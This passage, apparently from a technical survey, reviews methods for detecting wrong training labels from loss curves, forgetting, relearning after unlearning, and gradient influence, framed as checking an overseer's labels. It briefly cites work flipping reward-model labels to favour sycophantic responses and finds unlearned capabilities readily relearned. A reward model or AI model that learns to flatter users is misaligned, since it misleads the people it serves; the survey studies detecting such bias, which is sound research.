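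Some detectors also use entropy, which measures how widely a prediction is spread over the possible answers, regardless of the label. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that entropy stays high for mislabelled images and falls for correctly labelled ones, but that entropy alone can't separate mislabelled images from difficult ones with correct labels. It helped to add how often the predictions matched the label over the run. Entropy could mislead at first when a label contradicts what the model believes, because a model that firmly believes another answer starts with low entropy.

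### Detectors that use the whole trajectory

All these averages ignore order. If B's five probabilities were reversed, so that the model started out giving the label a high probability and ended by giving it a low one, the mean, the deviation and the area under the margin would stay the same. A detector that takes the whole sequence as input can distinguish the original order from the reversed one.

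To build such a detector, Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, changed some of the labels in a fairly clean image dataset, trained an image network on it, and recorded the probability the network gave each label at every epoch. They then trained an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, to identify the changed labels from these records. The trained LSTM could also score records from other datasets.

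A detector trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, transferred well to clothing photographs whose labels came from web searches. Removing the images it flagged raised test accuracy from 64.2% to 68.2%, while removing those flagged by the area under the margin raised it to 66.5%. On CIFAR-100 with artificial label errors, the two methods performed about equally well.

Jia and colleagues examined three of the detector's correct decisions and found that the first half of training influenced them most. The second half also contributed, and during it mislabelled images had more variable probabilities, much like B in its last two epochs. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) applies a simpler version of the idea to medical images, using six hand-designed features, including the average loss before and after its main drop.

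A detector of this kind sorts examples into mislabelled and clean, but a model can also learn an example slowly for other reasons. *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by building six reference groups: typical images, atypical images, images with added noise, images with random labels, images unlike the rest of the dataset, and pure noise with random labels. Each group had 250 examples, which stayed in the training set so that their losses developed under the same conditions as those of the other examples.

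To classify a new example, the method finds the 20 reference examples whose losses at successive epochs are closest to its own. If 14 of the 20 have random labels, the example gets a 70% probability of being mislabelled. The method identified the right group for about 82% of held-out examples from the four groups that were easiest to separate.

Accuracy fell to about 78% when Siddiqui and colleagues included both images with random labels and images unlike the rest, because the loss curves of those two groups overlapped. An overseer's correct label for an unusual case could therefore produce nearly the same loss curve as a wrong label for an ordinary case.

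The approach could still suit checking an overseer, because developers can choose the reference groups. After measuring what a model believes, they could plant false labels on questions it answers correctly, correct labels on questions it gets wrong, and labels about invented people. The loss curves might separate contradicted labels from novel ones, and would also show whether false labels look different from corrections. Siddiqui and colleagues tested the approach only on images, so using it on language models remains a proposal.

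### Labels that people dispute

Another reason for a stubborn loss is that the question has no agreed answer. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied this with items from SNLI and MNLI (a similar dataset with more varied text) that 100 people had each labelled. If q_c is the share of people who chose answer c, then their disagreement is

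H = −(sum over the three answers of q_c × ln q_c)

The entropy of the votes is zero when everyone agrees and 1.10 when the votes split evenly among three answers. A 90–10 split gives 0.33. Steele counts items below 0.4 as clean and those at 0.7 or above as contested. An even split between two answers gives only 0.69, so every contested item had votes for all three.

The label for training was the majority answer. Steele added 20,000 ordinary examples to each training set, trained for five epochs, and recorded the loss ℓ_t on the multiply labelled items at 39 checkpoints. The summary score is the area under the loss curve:

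AULC = (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_39) / 39

The same average over the five readings in the earlier table is 0.15 for A, 1.71 for B and 0.70 for C, which puts them in the same order as their mean probabilities. The area and the data-map mean also ranked examples almost identically in Steele's runs, with a correlation stronger than −0.99, so developers gain little by computing both.

Steele trained six pretrained models, from DistilBERT with 66 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 3 billion, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their inner dimension, the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. Steele also fully fine-tuned the four smaller models.

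Items that people disagreed about had larger areas in all 25 combinations of model, dataset and training method. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.43, and 21 remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. The strongest correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation between items. The correlations were much weaker on MNLI than on SNLI.

The direction of the loss was more surprising. Under LoRA, the loss on contested items ended higher than it began, in every model. The table gives the average change on SNLI from the first checkpoint to the last:

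| Model | Clean, LoRA rank 4 | Contested, LoRA rank 4 | Contested, LoRA rank 16 | Contested, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | −0.586 | +0.170 | +0.161 | −0.751 |
| BERT | −0.135 | +0.076 | +0.161 | −0.711 |
| DistilBERT | −0.335 | +0.058 | +0.119 | −0.547 |
| DeBERTa v3 | −0.048 | +0.019 | +0.050 | −0.047 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.412 | +0.085 | +0.112 | not run |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.467 | +0.098 | +0.131 | not run |

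Steele attributes the rise mainly to LoRA's limited rank. A small correction that fits the clean items, which are the majority, may not have enough capacity left to fit the contested ones. Comparisons with other training methods support the view that something about LoRA matters. Full fine-tuning on the same data lowered the loss on both groups. So did IA3, which also trains few parameters, though the change for contested items was close to zero (−0.003) and Steele tried it on only one model. Unreliable majority labels don't seem to be the cause, because training RoBERTa on the full distribution of votes left the rise almost unchanged, at 0.176.

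If low rank caused the rise, a higher rank should shrink it, but in five of the six models the rise was larger at rank 16 than at rank 4. The LoRA runs may instead have ended before memorisation began. A label that contradicts those of many similar examples can lose probability before it recovers, as in the eleven-example case above. Steele used the same learning rate for every method to isolate the effect of rank, and the LoRA runs learned less. RoBERTa reached 54 to 60% accuracy on held-out items at rank 4, compared with 67 to 69% with full fine-tuning. Longer LoRA runs, or runs at a higher learning rate, would show whether the loss eventually falls.

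In a single run of RoBERTa at rank 4, the average gradients of clean and contested items pointed in similar directions throughout, with a cosine similarity of around 0.8. This is hard to reconcile with either account, because a small gradient descent step on either group should therefore have reduced the loss on both. However, the actual steps also depended on the 20,000 other examples, which this comparison left out.

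The labels on Steele's items did not contradict the models' beliefs in the sense used here, because the models answered through a newly added classification layer and had no favoured answer before training. Steele came closest to testing wrong labels in a small experiment that replaced 30 or 60% of the clean items' labels with random ones. The average area for clean items rose only from 0.719 to 0.726 with 30% replaced and 0.728 with 60%. The main lesson for anyone checking an overseer is that a rising loss may mark a question on which reasonable people differ. Collecting a few more human answers to the flagged questions would help identify such cases without relying on the model.

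### Training for one to three epochs

These scores were easy to compute because the researchers trained for many epochs, five or six in the language experiments and 150 in some of the image experiments. Developers often fine-tune language models for only one to three epochs. If they take one reading per epoch, they have at most three numbers from which to compute the deviation. Training might also end while a label like B still has a low probability.

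Pretrained models can also memorise too fast for such readings to capture. Howard and Whitaker (2023) fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice science questions for three epochs in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* The training loss fell suddenly from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch and to below 0.2 at the end of the second, but hardly moved within the second and third. They concluded that the model was memorising questions after one or two viewings. If so, wrong and correct labels may both look learned by the second reading. They also suggest that a model shown ten examples of a common relationship and then one counterexample might remember the counterexample.

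How well the model memorised a question also depended on the learning rate when the question appeared. In a two-epoch run with the questions in the same order both times, the model showed little memory of questions first shown while the learning rate was still low. A label could therefore seem slow to learn merely because of when it appeared in training. Comparing each example with others from nearby batches would remove much of this effect.

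The model also became overconfident as it memorised, which distorts any score built from its probabilities. Adjusting those probabilities to match how often the model is right may help. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, found that this made detection more accurate and robust, though they did not study short fine-tuning runs.

Developers can record the loss and margin of every label before fine-tuning starts. This requires no training and gives the most direct measure of how far a label contradicts what the model already favours. During the run, they can take readings several times per epoch instead of once. Steele used 39 checkpoints over five epochs, or about eight per epoch, and limited the computation by tracking under 6% of the training examples. Swayamdipta and colleagues advise ignoring the first few steps, until training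 has stabilised.

Developers can also train a separate model for more epochs, just to detect suspect labels, and then discard it. Or they can split the data, train on one part and score the other, so that the model can't have memorised the labels it is scoring. Pickler and colleagues found that splitting the data did not consistently improve detection in their image and table datasets, where long training runs already provided plenty of data for the ordinary scores.

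During the first epoch, an example's own label has no influence on the weights until the model trains on it, so any earlier change in its loss comes from the other examples. If the loss on most of the examples still waiting falls as the model learns the task, but the loss on one rises, the labels the model has already trained on are pushing it away from that example's label. None of these studies tested this as a way to detect false labels, and it would miss a false label on a subject that no other example covers.

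## Detecting suspect labels from forgetting and relearning

A network that has learned an example's label can forget it while training on other examples. The example's own gradient pushes the network towards the label only when the example is in the batch, but conflicting examples can push it away in any batch. A label is therefore suspect if the network keeps forgetting it, or forgets it quickly once training on that example stops.

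### Counting forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted these losses. A forgetting event is a change from predicting an example's label to not predicting it. Checking every example after every gradient step would be too expensive, so they check an example only when it appears in a batch:

1. Set every example's count to zero and its previous result to "wrong".
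2. Draw a batch and check whether the network predicts each example's label.
3. Add one to the count of every example whose previous result was "right" and whose new result is "wrong".
4. Store the new results, take the gradient step and draw the next batch.

"Right" here means only that the prediction matches the label, which may be false. The count is a lower bound, because the network can forget and relearn an example between two checks.

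Here is the count for the three invented examples from the data map, with one check per epoch and only two possible answers:

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right | 0 |
| B | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 0 |
| C | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | 2 |

The count picks out C but is zero for both A, which the network learns at once, and B, which it memorises at the last moment. An example the network never learns would also score zero, so Toneva and colleagues rank such examples as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often. That rule doesn't apply to B, because the network did learn it.

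Toneva and colleagues found that, across five training runs, 91.7% of the examples in MNIST, 75.3% in a version of MNIST with the pixels rearranged, and 31.3% in CIFAR-10 were "unforgettable", meaning that the network learned them and never forgot them. The number of times each CIFAR-10 example was forgotten was fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs. When the researchers shuffled the gradients to see how much forgetting would happen by chance, they found at most two forgetting events per example.

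They then randomly changed the labels of 20% of CIFAR-10. The most forgotten examples were ones with changed labels, and none of the changed examples was unforgettable. The network forgot the same images much less when they had their original labels, so the changed labels caused the extra forgetting. But adding heavy noise to the pixels of 20% of the images, instead of changing their labels, produced a similar distribution of forgetting counts, so a high count can come from a bad input as well as a bad label.

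A useful example can also have a high forgetting count. Toneva and colleagues removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 training examples that the network forgot least, and training on the rest gave the same accuracy on new images. Removing examples with higher counts generally reduced accuracy more, although this trend reversed for some of the most forgotten examples, possibly because they included mislabelled ones.

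The forgetting count did poorly as an error detector in later tests. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) gave 10% of the images in several datasets a wrong label and measured each detector's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The forgetting count scored 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.30 on CIFAR-100, where the network forgot mislabelled images less often than correct ones. Maini and colleagues suspect that, as with B, the network learned many wrong labels too late to forget them repeatedly. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on randomly altered copies of the CIFAR-10 images, while Maini and colleagues stopped after 100 epochs, or sooner if the network had fitted everything. These differences in training may explain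 the different results, but neither group tested this.

Forgetting counts are even less informative for pretrained language models, because these models forget fewer examples. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. BERT forgot only 3% of the examples at least once, compared with 10% for the same network without pretraining and 71% for an older recurrent network. On biomedical text the figures were 17%, 26% and 97%.

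When Tänzer and colleagues added wrong labels to the training data, BERT learned the general pattern first, then stopped improving for several epochs before it began to memorise the wrong labels. Clustering examples by their loss identified the wrong labels with an F1 score above 90%. For fine-tuned language models, loss is therefore probably a better signal than the number of forgetting events.

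### Forgetting while training on new data

Maini and colleagues get around the problem of late learning by waiting until the network has fitted every label and then training it on different data:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a network on the first half until it predicts every label there, including the wrong ones.
3. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
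4. After each epoch, check its predictions on the first half.
5. For each first-half example, record the earliest epoch from which the network never gives its label again.

That epoch is the example's second-split forgetting time, and an early one makes the label suspect. Repeating the procedure with the halves swapped would score the rest of the data.

This should work because the network no longer trains on first-half examples during step 3. If one of them is a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", the network soon changes its answer because the second half contains many similar cats labelled "cat". A rare example has few similar ones in the second half, so training on that half does little to change the network's answer. The network is slow to learn an example from a common but complex category, but similar second-half examples with the same label help the network retain it.

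Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier, assuming that the second half contains no wrong labels and nothing similar to the rare examples. With unlimited training, the classifier gives mislabelled examples their true labels, classifies rare examples correctly only about half the time, and still classifies complex examples correctly. At some earlier point, it has very probably stopped predicting the wrong labels but still classifies the rare examples correctly.

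Their experiments put 10% wrong labels in both halves. The AUCs on four of the five image datasets were:

| Score | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.377 |
| Learning time | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.973 |
| Share of epochs with the label predicted | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.998 |
| Average probability of the label | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.965 |
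| Second-split forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.997 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.998 |

Maini and colleagues summarise the CIFAR-10 result as 0.94 for second-split forgetting against 0.58 to 0.90 for measures taken during the first half of the procedure. That range leaves out the average probability of the label, which scored slightly higher than second-split forgetting, at 0.947. On CIFAR-100, counting the epochs in which the network predicted the label also worked better than second-split forgetting. Second-split forgetting is clearly better than learning time, but not always better than a simple average over the first training run. Combining learning and forgetting times gave the best or joint best result on every dataset.

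The stronger argument for second-split forgetting is that it separates wrong labels from correct ones that are slow to learn. Maini and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with the more complex CIFAR-10 photographs and gave 10% of each a wrong label. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled images, but it forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner. In another experiment, they varied the number of training images from different subgroups of CIFAR-100. The network learned rare subgroups later, but rarity had little relation to forgetting time.

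Removing the examples that the network learned last could discard useful rare cases. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, removing the examples the network forgot first improved accuracy on new images, while removing those it learned last did little better than removing examples at random.

But the method needs similar examples in the second half. When Maini and colleagues put wrong labels on synthetic examples from rare groups, the network kept those labels about as long as correct ones from the same groups. A network can also forget correct labels early if it has learned a misleading shortcut. One trained to distinguish horses from aeroplanes quickly forgot horses against blue backgrounds and aeroplanes against green ones, apparently because it relied on the background.

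The learning rate also matters, because at a very low rate the network can fit the second half without forgetting much of the first, and the signal disappears. The choice of optimiser matters less. With Adam, whose variants are common in language-model training, the network learned many correct and wrong labels at about the same time, but forgetting time still separated them.

Pretraining could also weaken the signal because a model that already agrees with nearly all the second-half labels changes slowly when trained on them, so it might keep a false label for a long time. In the eleven-example case, suppose a network has fitted the odd label to a probability of 0.9 and now trains only on ten new, similar examples with the opposite label, with K still 0.3 between different examples. Each time the log-odds of the new labels rise by 1, those of the odd label fall by 0.81, so the network forgets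 the odd label once the new labels' log-odds have risen by 2.7. That takes 4.5 units of time if the new labels start at a probability of 0.5, 35 if they start at 0.9, and 376 if they start at 0.99.

Maini and colleagues tried the method on one pretrained language model, BERT, which they trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They list ten sentences that BERT forgot by the third epoch of second-half training, and all ten have wrong labels. One is "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", labelled negative. This is encouraging, but the list doesn't show how many wrong labels the method missed. Like Steele's models, BERT had no favoured answer for the labels to contradict.

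The second half of the data can come from a different source than the first. In one experiment, Maini and colleagues trained a network on automatically labeled generated images, then on real CIFAR-10 images. Removing the generated images that the network forgot fastest improved accuracy by up to 10% for one image generator and by less than 2% for a better one. Developers could train a copy of a model on an overseer's labels, then on a smaller set of carefully checked labels, and recheck the overseer's labels that the copy forgets first. The checked labels would need to cover the same subjects as the overseer's and include something the copy hasn't already learned.

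### Relearning what a model no longer shows

A model that stops giving an answer may still store the information behind it. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared language models before and after further training by counting the questions that changed from right to wrong. Some of these changes happen because a lucky guess is followed by an unlucky one. For questions with k options, they estimate that share as

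chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, this comes to 2% of the questions. Harmon and colleagues point out that even the forgetting that remains after this correction may reflect a failure to elicit the information rather than a loss of it.

Relearning speed offers a way to test for stored information. In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described what became known as the savings effect, in which people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. For a neural network, the savings can be written as

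savings = 1 − (steps to relearn / steps for a matched model that never learned it)

In second-split forgetting, losing a label quickly suggests that it conflicts with other examples, but here, learning an answer unusually quickly suggests that the model has already learned something related.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this on models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove a particular capability. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs nearly matched. As a control, they trained a randomly initialized network to reproduce the same outputs, a process called distillation.

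All three models now behaved almost identically, but they did not learn Korean at the same speed. Lee and colleagues trained each on Korean for up to 500 steps at ten different learning rates and compared the best results at each point. The formerly bilingual model learned much faster than the English-only model, while the distilled network learned about as slowly as the English-only one. The same happened with multiplication and division in place of Korean, and addition and subtraction in place of English. So matching a model's outputs to those of a model that never had the knowledge doesn't remove all of it.

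Lee and colleagues also tried three standard unlearning methods. Models that had only been through unlearning recovered the capability quickly, and distilling them into new networks slowed recovery, though one method gave weaker results in arithmetic. They also shrank an unlearned model's weights and added random noise before distillation. The more they disrupted the original weights, the more slowly the model relearned, which supports the idea that the fast relearning came from something stored in the weights.

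But besides knowing Korean, the bilingual model had trained on twice as much text as the English-only one, and having learned any second language might make a new one easier to learn. A comparison with a model that had learned English and a language other than Korean would help rule out these explanations.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) included such a control in their speech recognition study, *Lost but not erased*. They trained models on German and then switched them abruptly to French, to imitate children adopted into another country. To measure how much German survived, they connected the models' sound-processing part to the original German text decoder. The decoder's accuracy at predicting the next piece of a word fell to 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.4% it got with shuffled audio. In French, the models ended up about as accurate as models trained only on French.

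Plantinga and colleagues then trained them on German again. The models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English before French. Learning English first therefore saved less than 2% of the steps, so most of the advantage came from earlier exposure to German.

To find which layers held the advantage, they swapped groups of layers between the German-then-French models and the French-only ones. To make the transplanted layers work with the rest of the network, they briefly trained part of them on French after each swap, then measured how fast both models learned German. They compared the two altered models with each other to control for damage from the swap. The gap in learning speed shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. The models therefore relearned German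 faster mainly because they had kept low-level features, rather than a hidden memory of its words. A model that relearns quickly has kept something useful, but that may be much less than the answer it is learning.

More specific information can survive unlearning too. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a language model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and applied unlearning to the facts about ten of them. They then trained the model on one of two sets of questions and tested whether it could again give the ten authors' full names. One set asked other things about the same ten authors and included their names. The other asked for the full names of different authors. In one comparison, training on the first set restored none of the missing names even after many steps, while training on the second restored some after only a few. The second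 set did not contain those names, so the model must have retained them.

The names came back mostly because of the form of the questions. Yoon and colleagues found that the questions about different authors produced gradients closer to those of the original name questions. Relearning speed can therefore depend on wording as well as knowledge, so a fair comparison needs the same question format and the same number of gradient steps for both models. Yoon and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark that had compared datasets of different sizes after one epoch each. The apparent advantage of training on a related topic largely disappeared when every dataset got the same number of steps.

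Relearning speed is therefore hard to interpret without a matched model that never had the knowledge. Lee and colleagues could train one because their models had only 100 to 300 million parameters and they controlled all the training data. Developers of large language models can't realistically repeat pretraining without one fact. They could instead compare how fast copies of the same model learn two answers with the same format and nearly the same starting probability. For the B58, they could pair "Volvo Buses", the hidden correct answer, with "Stellantis". If the model consistently learned hidden correct answers faster than equally improbable false ones, stored knowledge would be a plausible explanation. The test would need many pairs, since a single answer could be faster to learn merely because its words already appear in similar contexts.

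## Detecting suspect labels from gradient alignment

When a label conflicts with other examples, the model can take longer to learn it and may later forget it. Detecting this conflict from losses or forgetting takes many training steps, but gradients can reveal it in a single step because they give the direction in which each example pushes the weights.

### Norms, dot products and cosines

The per-example gradient g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i alone, with one number for each weight. Its norm |g_i| is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, and measures how hard the example pushes. To compare two examples, we multiply their gradients weight by weight and add up the results, which gives the dot product g_i · g_j. Dividing by both norms gives the cosine:

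cosine(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (|g_i| × |g_j|)

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The dot product predicts how a step on example i, with learning rate η, affects the loss on example j:

change in loss on j ≈ −η × (g_i · g_j)

Suppose a model has only two weights, both starting at zero, and chooses between two answers. Example A has input (2, 1), example B has input (1, 2), and their labels are opposite. The log-odds of A's label are 2w₁ + w₂, and those of B's label are −(w₁ + 2w₂). Both labels start at a probability of 0.5, so the gradients are (−1, −0.5) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Their dot product is −1 and their cosine is −0.8.

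A step on A with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (0.1, 0.05). The loss on A falls from 0.69 to 0.58, but the loss on B rises from 0.69 to 0.80, close to the predicted increase of 0.1. If B had the same label as A, its gradient would be (−0.5, −1), and the same step would have lowered its loss to 0.60.

The gradient norm by itself gives little information beyond the loss, because the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which shrinks towards zero as the model fits the label. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared the loss and the gradient norm after long training in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using 22 combinations of image network and wrongly labelled dataset. The average AUC for detecting wrong labels was 0.838 for the loss and 0.830 for the gradient norm. Any extra information that gradients contain about a label is mostly in their direction.

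### TracIn and influence functions

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, extended the one-step prediction to a whole training run. Their method, TracIn, estimates how much all the steps on a training example z reduced the loss on another example z′:

TracIn(z, z′) = sum over the steps t that used z of η_t × g_t(z) · g_t(z′)

A positive score makes z a proponent of z′, and a negative score makes it an opponent. If each step uses one example and we replace the dot products with the exact changes in loss, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in loss on z′.

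Replaying every step would be impractical, so the usual version adds up the dot products at a few saved checkpoints, which can make the estimate less accurate (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The choice of checkpoints also affects which errors the method finds. In Garima and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, using the checkpoint after 30 epochs placed more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top of the ranking, while using the one after 150 epochs placed more mislabelled trucks there.

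"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tests error detection by changing 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels to the wrong class that a trained network found most likely. It then ranks the images by self-influence, the TracIn score for an image's influence on itself. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, while two competing methods found less than half. Someone checking that top 20% would still have to look at two or three images for every error. Because self-influence is a sum of squared gradient norms, the result shows that wrongly labeled images keep producing large gradients during training. It doesn't show that those gradients oppose the gradients of other examples.

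Influence functions estimate what would happen if we removed z from the training set and trained again. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to machine learning:

change in loss on z′ from removing z ≈ (1/n) × g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ᵀ turns the first gradient into a row, so without H⁻¹ the product would be an ordinary dot product. H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient for each weight changes when any weight changes. Its inverse amplifies gradients in directions where moving the weights raises the loss on the other training examples only slightly. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which is generally untrue of neural networks. On a simple digit classifier that satisfied the assumptions, the estimates closely matched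 the results of actual retraining.

The two methods can disagree when a training set contains near-copies. Removing one copy may change nothing, so influence functions can give every copy a low score even if the copies have a large effect together. TracIn counts the steps on each copy, so it is probably better for finding a mistake that an overseer repeated on many similar questions.

The Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 64 billion billion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to estimate influence functions for models with up to 52 billion weights. But in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors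 in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that changing a model's weights doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

TracIn avoids the Hessian but needs a gradient for every example at every checkpoint. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters is 16 gigabytes, so researchers compress the gradients in ways that roughly preserve their dot products. *LoRIF* (2026) stores a compact factorised version of each layer's gradient, which made it practical to trace training data for a model with 70 billion parameters. On the small model GPT-2, EK-FAC was more accurate but orders of magnitude slower.

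### Alignment with what?

A gradient is only aligned or misaligned with some reference set, and the choice of reference set determines what a conflict means:

| Reference set | What it means if the example opposes it |
|---|---|
| The rest of the training data | The label doesn't fit the pattern in the other labels |
| Trusted labels | Training on the example would make the model worse at matching those labels |
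| The model's own favoured answers | The label would push the model away from what it already believes |
| Examples of safe behaviour | Training on the example would make the model less safe |

The label "Volvo" for the B58 could agree with trusted labels but conflict with the model's own answers, and have no effect on safety. Only the comparison with the model's own answers directly tests what the model believes, but most of the evidence concerns the other three comparisons.

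### Alignment with the rest of the training data

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, compare each example with the others in its batch. For a batch of B examples, the average alignment of example j is

c_j = (sum over i ≠ j of g_i · g_j) / (B − 1)

Leaving out the example itself is important because the dot product of its gradient with itself is |g_j|², which is always positive and tends to be largest for outliers. Including it would make a strange example look well supported.

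They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 64 examples from each batch of 128, chosen using this alignment. In one experiment, they replaced 20% of the responses with responses to other prompts. Only 3.6% of the examples their method chose had a replaced response, compared with 27.5% and 29.8% for two methods that included each example in its own comparison, and 43.6% for choosing the examples with the highest loss. Their method added about 5% to the time per training step.

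Leaving an example out is only weak evidence that its label is wrong. A batch would contain about 26 replaced responses, of which the method chose about two. The other 24 or so were among the 64 examples it left out, so about 40 of those 64 had nothing wrong with them. The replaced responses were also answers to entirely different prompts, which should be easier to spot than a plausible false answer to the right question.

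Li, Fan and colleagues wanted to find wrong labels that a network had already fitted. In their label-swap audit, they ignore the size of the gradient and look at how it is distributed over the weights:

1. Compute each example's gradient, drop the minus signs and scale the numbers to add up to one.
2. Average these patterns over all examples with the same label.
3. For each example, find the other label whose average pattern is most similar to the example's own.
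4. Give the example that label and compute its pattern again.
5. Flag the example if it fits in better with its new label than it did with the old one.

If a cat has the label "dog", its pattern combines the model's internal activations for a cat with the errors for a dog label, so it matches neither class well. Changing the label to "cat" makes the two parts consistent.

One network trained on CIFAR-10 with human labels, 40% of them wrong, had fitted 99% of the wrong labels. The audit still detected wrong labels with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.757 for the loss. It flagged 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags were correct. It worked less well on text, where its AUC averaged 0.723 across nine settings. Other scores computed from the final model averaged between 0.53 and 0.58, and TracIn, which also used earlier checkpoints, averaged 0.760.

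The audit found only 11 to 18% of the label errors on easily confused images, those where fewer than 90% of people had agreed on the true class. It also needs a fixed set of labels with many examples of each, so it can't be applied directly to open-ended questions.

### Alignment with the model's own answers

The audit compares two labels for the same example, which is close to comparing the overseer's label with the model's own answer. But its averages come from the training labels, so it tests whether a label is consistent with those labels rather than with what the model believed before training.

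A direct comparison on the same question would not help. If there are only two possible answers, their gradients always point in exactly opposite directions, so the cosine is −1 whether the model favours its own answer at 51% or 99%. Averaging over answers sampled from the model does not work either, because their gradients cancel out:

sum over all answers of p(answer) × g(answer) = 0

A better reference set would be related questions, each labelled with the answer the model favours. For the B58, these could be questions about other buses and engines. If the gradient of a new label opposed the gradients of these answers, learning the label would probably disturb the model's other beliefs. The label's starting probability can't show this. The comparison should use cosines, because a model's confident answers have gradients close to zero and would hardly affect a dot product. Experiments would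 have to show whether this proposal separates false labels from corrections.

### Alignment with trusted labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, come closest to checking an overseer. They studied reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's responses. Each training example has a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that a person preferred. If r is the reward model's score, the loss is

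loss = −ln σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Researchers took 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset and flipped some labels to imitate two biases. In one version, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In the other, they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and estimated how much each comparison raised its loss on a trusted set. For length bias, the trusted set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was both helpful and short. For sycophancy, it contained 171 in which the preferred response was helpful and objective.

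The influence scores detected flipped labels with an AUC of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while the other scoring methods reached about 0.6. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence scores also caught more flipped labels than OpenAI's GPT-4o did when prompted to choose the more helpful response.

Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels and had people check the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores. The reviewers judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with only 13 mislabelled in a random sample of 100. So the method can help an expert find real errors, but automatically discarding or flipping the flagged labels would be a mistake.

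The results depended heavily on the trusted set. Detection worked with as few as 50 trusted comparisons, but the AUC for length bias fell to 0.620 when the trusted comparisons came from a different dataset. The method also finds only errors that the trusted set can expose. A set that favours short, helpful responses is good for finding length bias, but is unlikely to reveal a false claim about the B58. The method can't be used at all when nobody can reliably judge the answers, because then there is no trusted set.

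Calculating the scores was feasible because LoRA left only 42 million numbers in each gradient. Even so, the gradients of 100,000 examples would have filled up to 16 terabytes. Compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes reduced the total to about 26 gigabytes. On a dataset of that size, compression took 11.1 hours and calculating the influence scores then took 92 seconds. The earlier method that this one builds on needed 28.8 hours.

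### Alignment with a safety set

Two recent methods use gradients to find training examples that make a model less safe. They detect harmful effects, not false labels.

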